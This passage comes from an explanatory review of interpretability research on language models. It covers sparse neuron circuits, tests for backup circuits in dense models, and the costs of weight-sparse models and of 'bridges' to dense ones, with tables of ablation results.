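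The researchers searched for a separate circuit of MLP neurons for each of 16 prompts and set all other MLP neurons to zero. Zero is a less arbitrary value here than in most models, because nearly all neurons are already at zero on any given token. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons restored at least 95 per cent of the right word's original probability, and the median size was 12 neurons. These circuits also rely on the model's attention heads, all of which kept running.

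Korznikov and colleagues then ablated each circuit in the full model. The results for five of the prompts vary widely:

| Next word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability left without the circuit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| read | 10 | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |

Ablating a larger set of 20 neurons still left 38 per cent of the probability for "read" and 63 per cent for "mirror". Korznikov and colleagues conclude that other pathways support the same words, so even a circuit of sparse, easily interpreted neurons may not be unique.

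In the "mirror" case, however, the change in probability understates the ablation's effect. Ablating the three neurons reduced the probability from 99.9 per cent to about 90 per cent, which lowered the odds from about 1,000:1 to about 9:1. The neurons clearly mattered, although the rest of the model could still predict the word without them.

### Searching for a backup circuit

Dense models can also contain circuits that pass demanding tests. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four dense models distinguish people from inanimate causes. A model should favour words for people, such as "officer", after "The victim was examined by the", and words for things or events after "The victim was blinded by the". They measured this preference as a margin, the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar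 number of inanimate nouns.

The circuits were large, needing 1.7 per cent of the edges in Qwen3 4B and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models to reach 85 per cent faithfulness. But a few edges were crucial. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges removed at least 94 per cent of the effect in every model, while ablating the most damaging of the other 20-edge sets tested removed 26 to 42 per cent.

Because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the IOI task, Punzo and colleagues checked whether these models had a backup circuit. They removed the whole circuit from the graph and searched the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. They also repeated the search after removing only the top 20 edges:

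| Model | Faithfulness of the full model with the top 20 edges ablated | Best circuit found without those edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The two columns are almost the same because keeping every edge except the top 20 amounts to ablating the top 20. The new search could do much better only if some of the remaining edges were counteracting others. The search therefore adds little to the earlier finding that the 20 edges are necessary.

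The search could also have missed a backup that shares connections with the main circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important. If two routes start with that connection, removing it breaks both, and the search finds neither. The backup heads in GPT-2 small would also be hard to find this way, because they depend on much of the same information about the names as the heads they replace.

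The type of ablation could also hide a backup. Punzo and colleagues ablated edges by giving them values from the opposite prompt, so these edges pushed the model towards the wrong kind of noun instead of contributing nothing. If the search also used these values for the removed edges, a backup would have had to overcome a misleading signal. They add that finding a backup might require a different search objective, other prompts or a much larger set of edges. Their result is good evidence against a compact, separate backup that this search could find, but not against redundancy in general.

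The circuits also generalized less well than their necessity might suggest. On passive sentences from another data set, where the possible answers were names instead of common nouns, the full models were 84 to 94 per cent accurate and the circuits only 5 to 52 per cent. So Punzo and colleagues do not claim to have found "the" circuit for animacy.

### The cost of sparsity and the use of bridges

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips process large blocks of numbers at once, so they save little work when non-zero weights are scattered among zeros. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights can be more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond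 tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described this as a challenge.

Sparse activations may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons per layer to 8 requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That estimate comes from small models trained on simple stories, so it may not hold for larger ones.

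Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, so they also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two to correspond through "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then edited a node in the sparse model's circuit for closing strings to mimic a string that had opened with a single quotation mark instead of a double one. When they translated this edit into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

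Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results cover only two tasks and one four-layer dense model. They show that a translated change can steer the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model normally uses the same circuit to compute the answer. A change can affect the output through a path that the model does not normally use, as with the directions that Makelov and colleagues patched.

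For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, by training a bridged sparse model on it. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its focus from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*.
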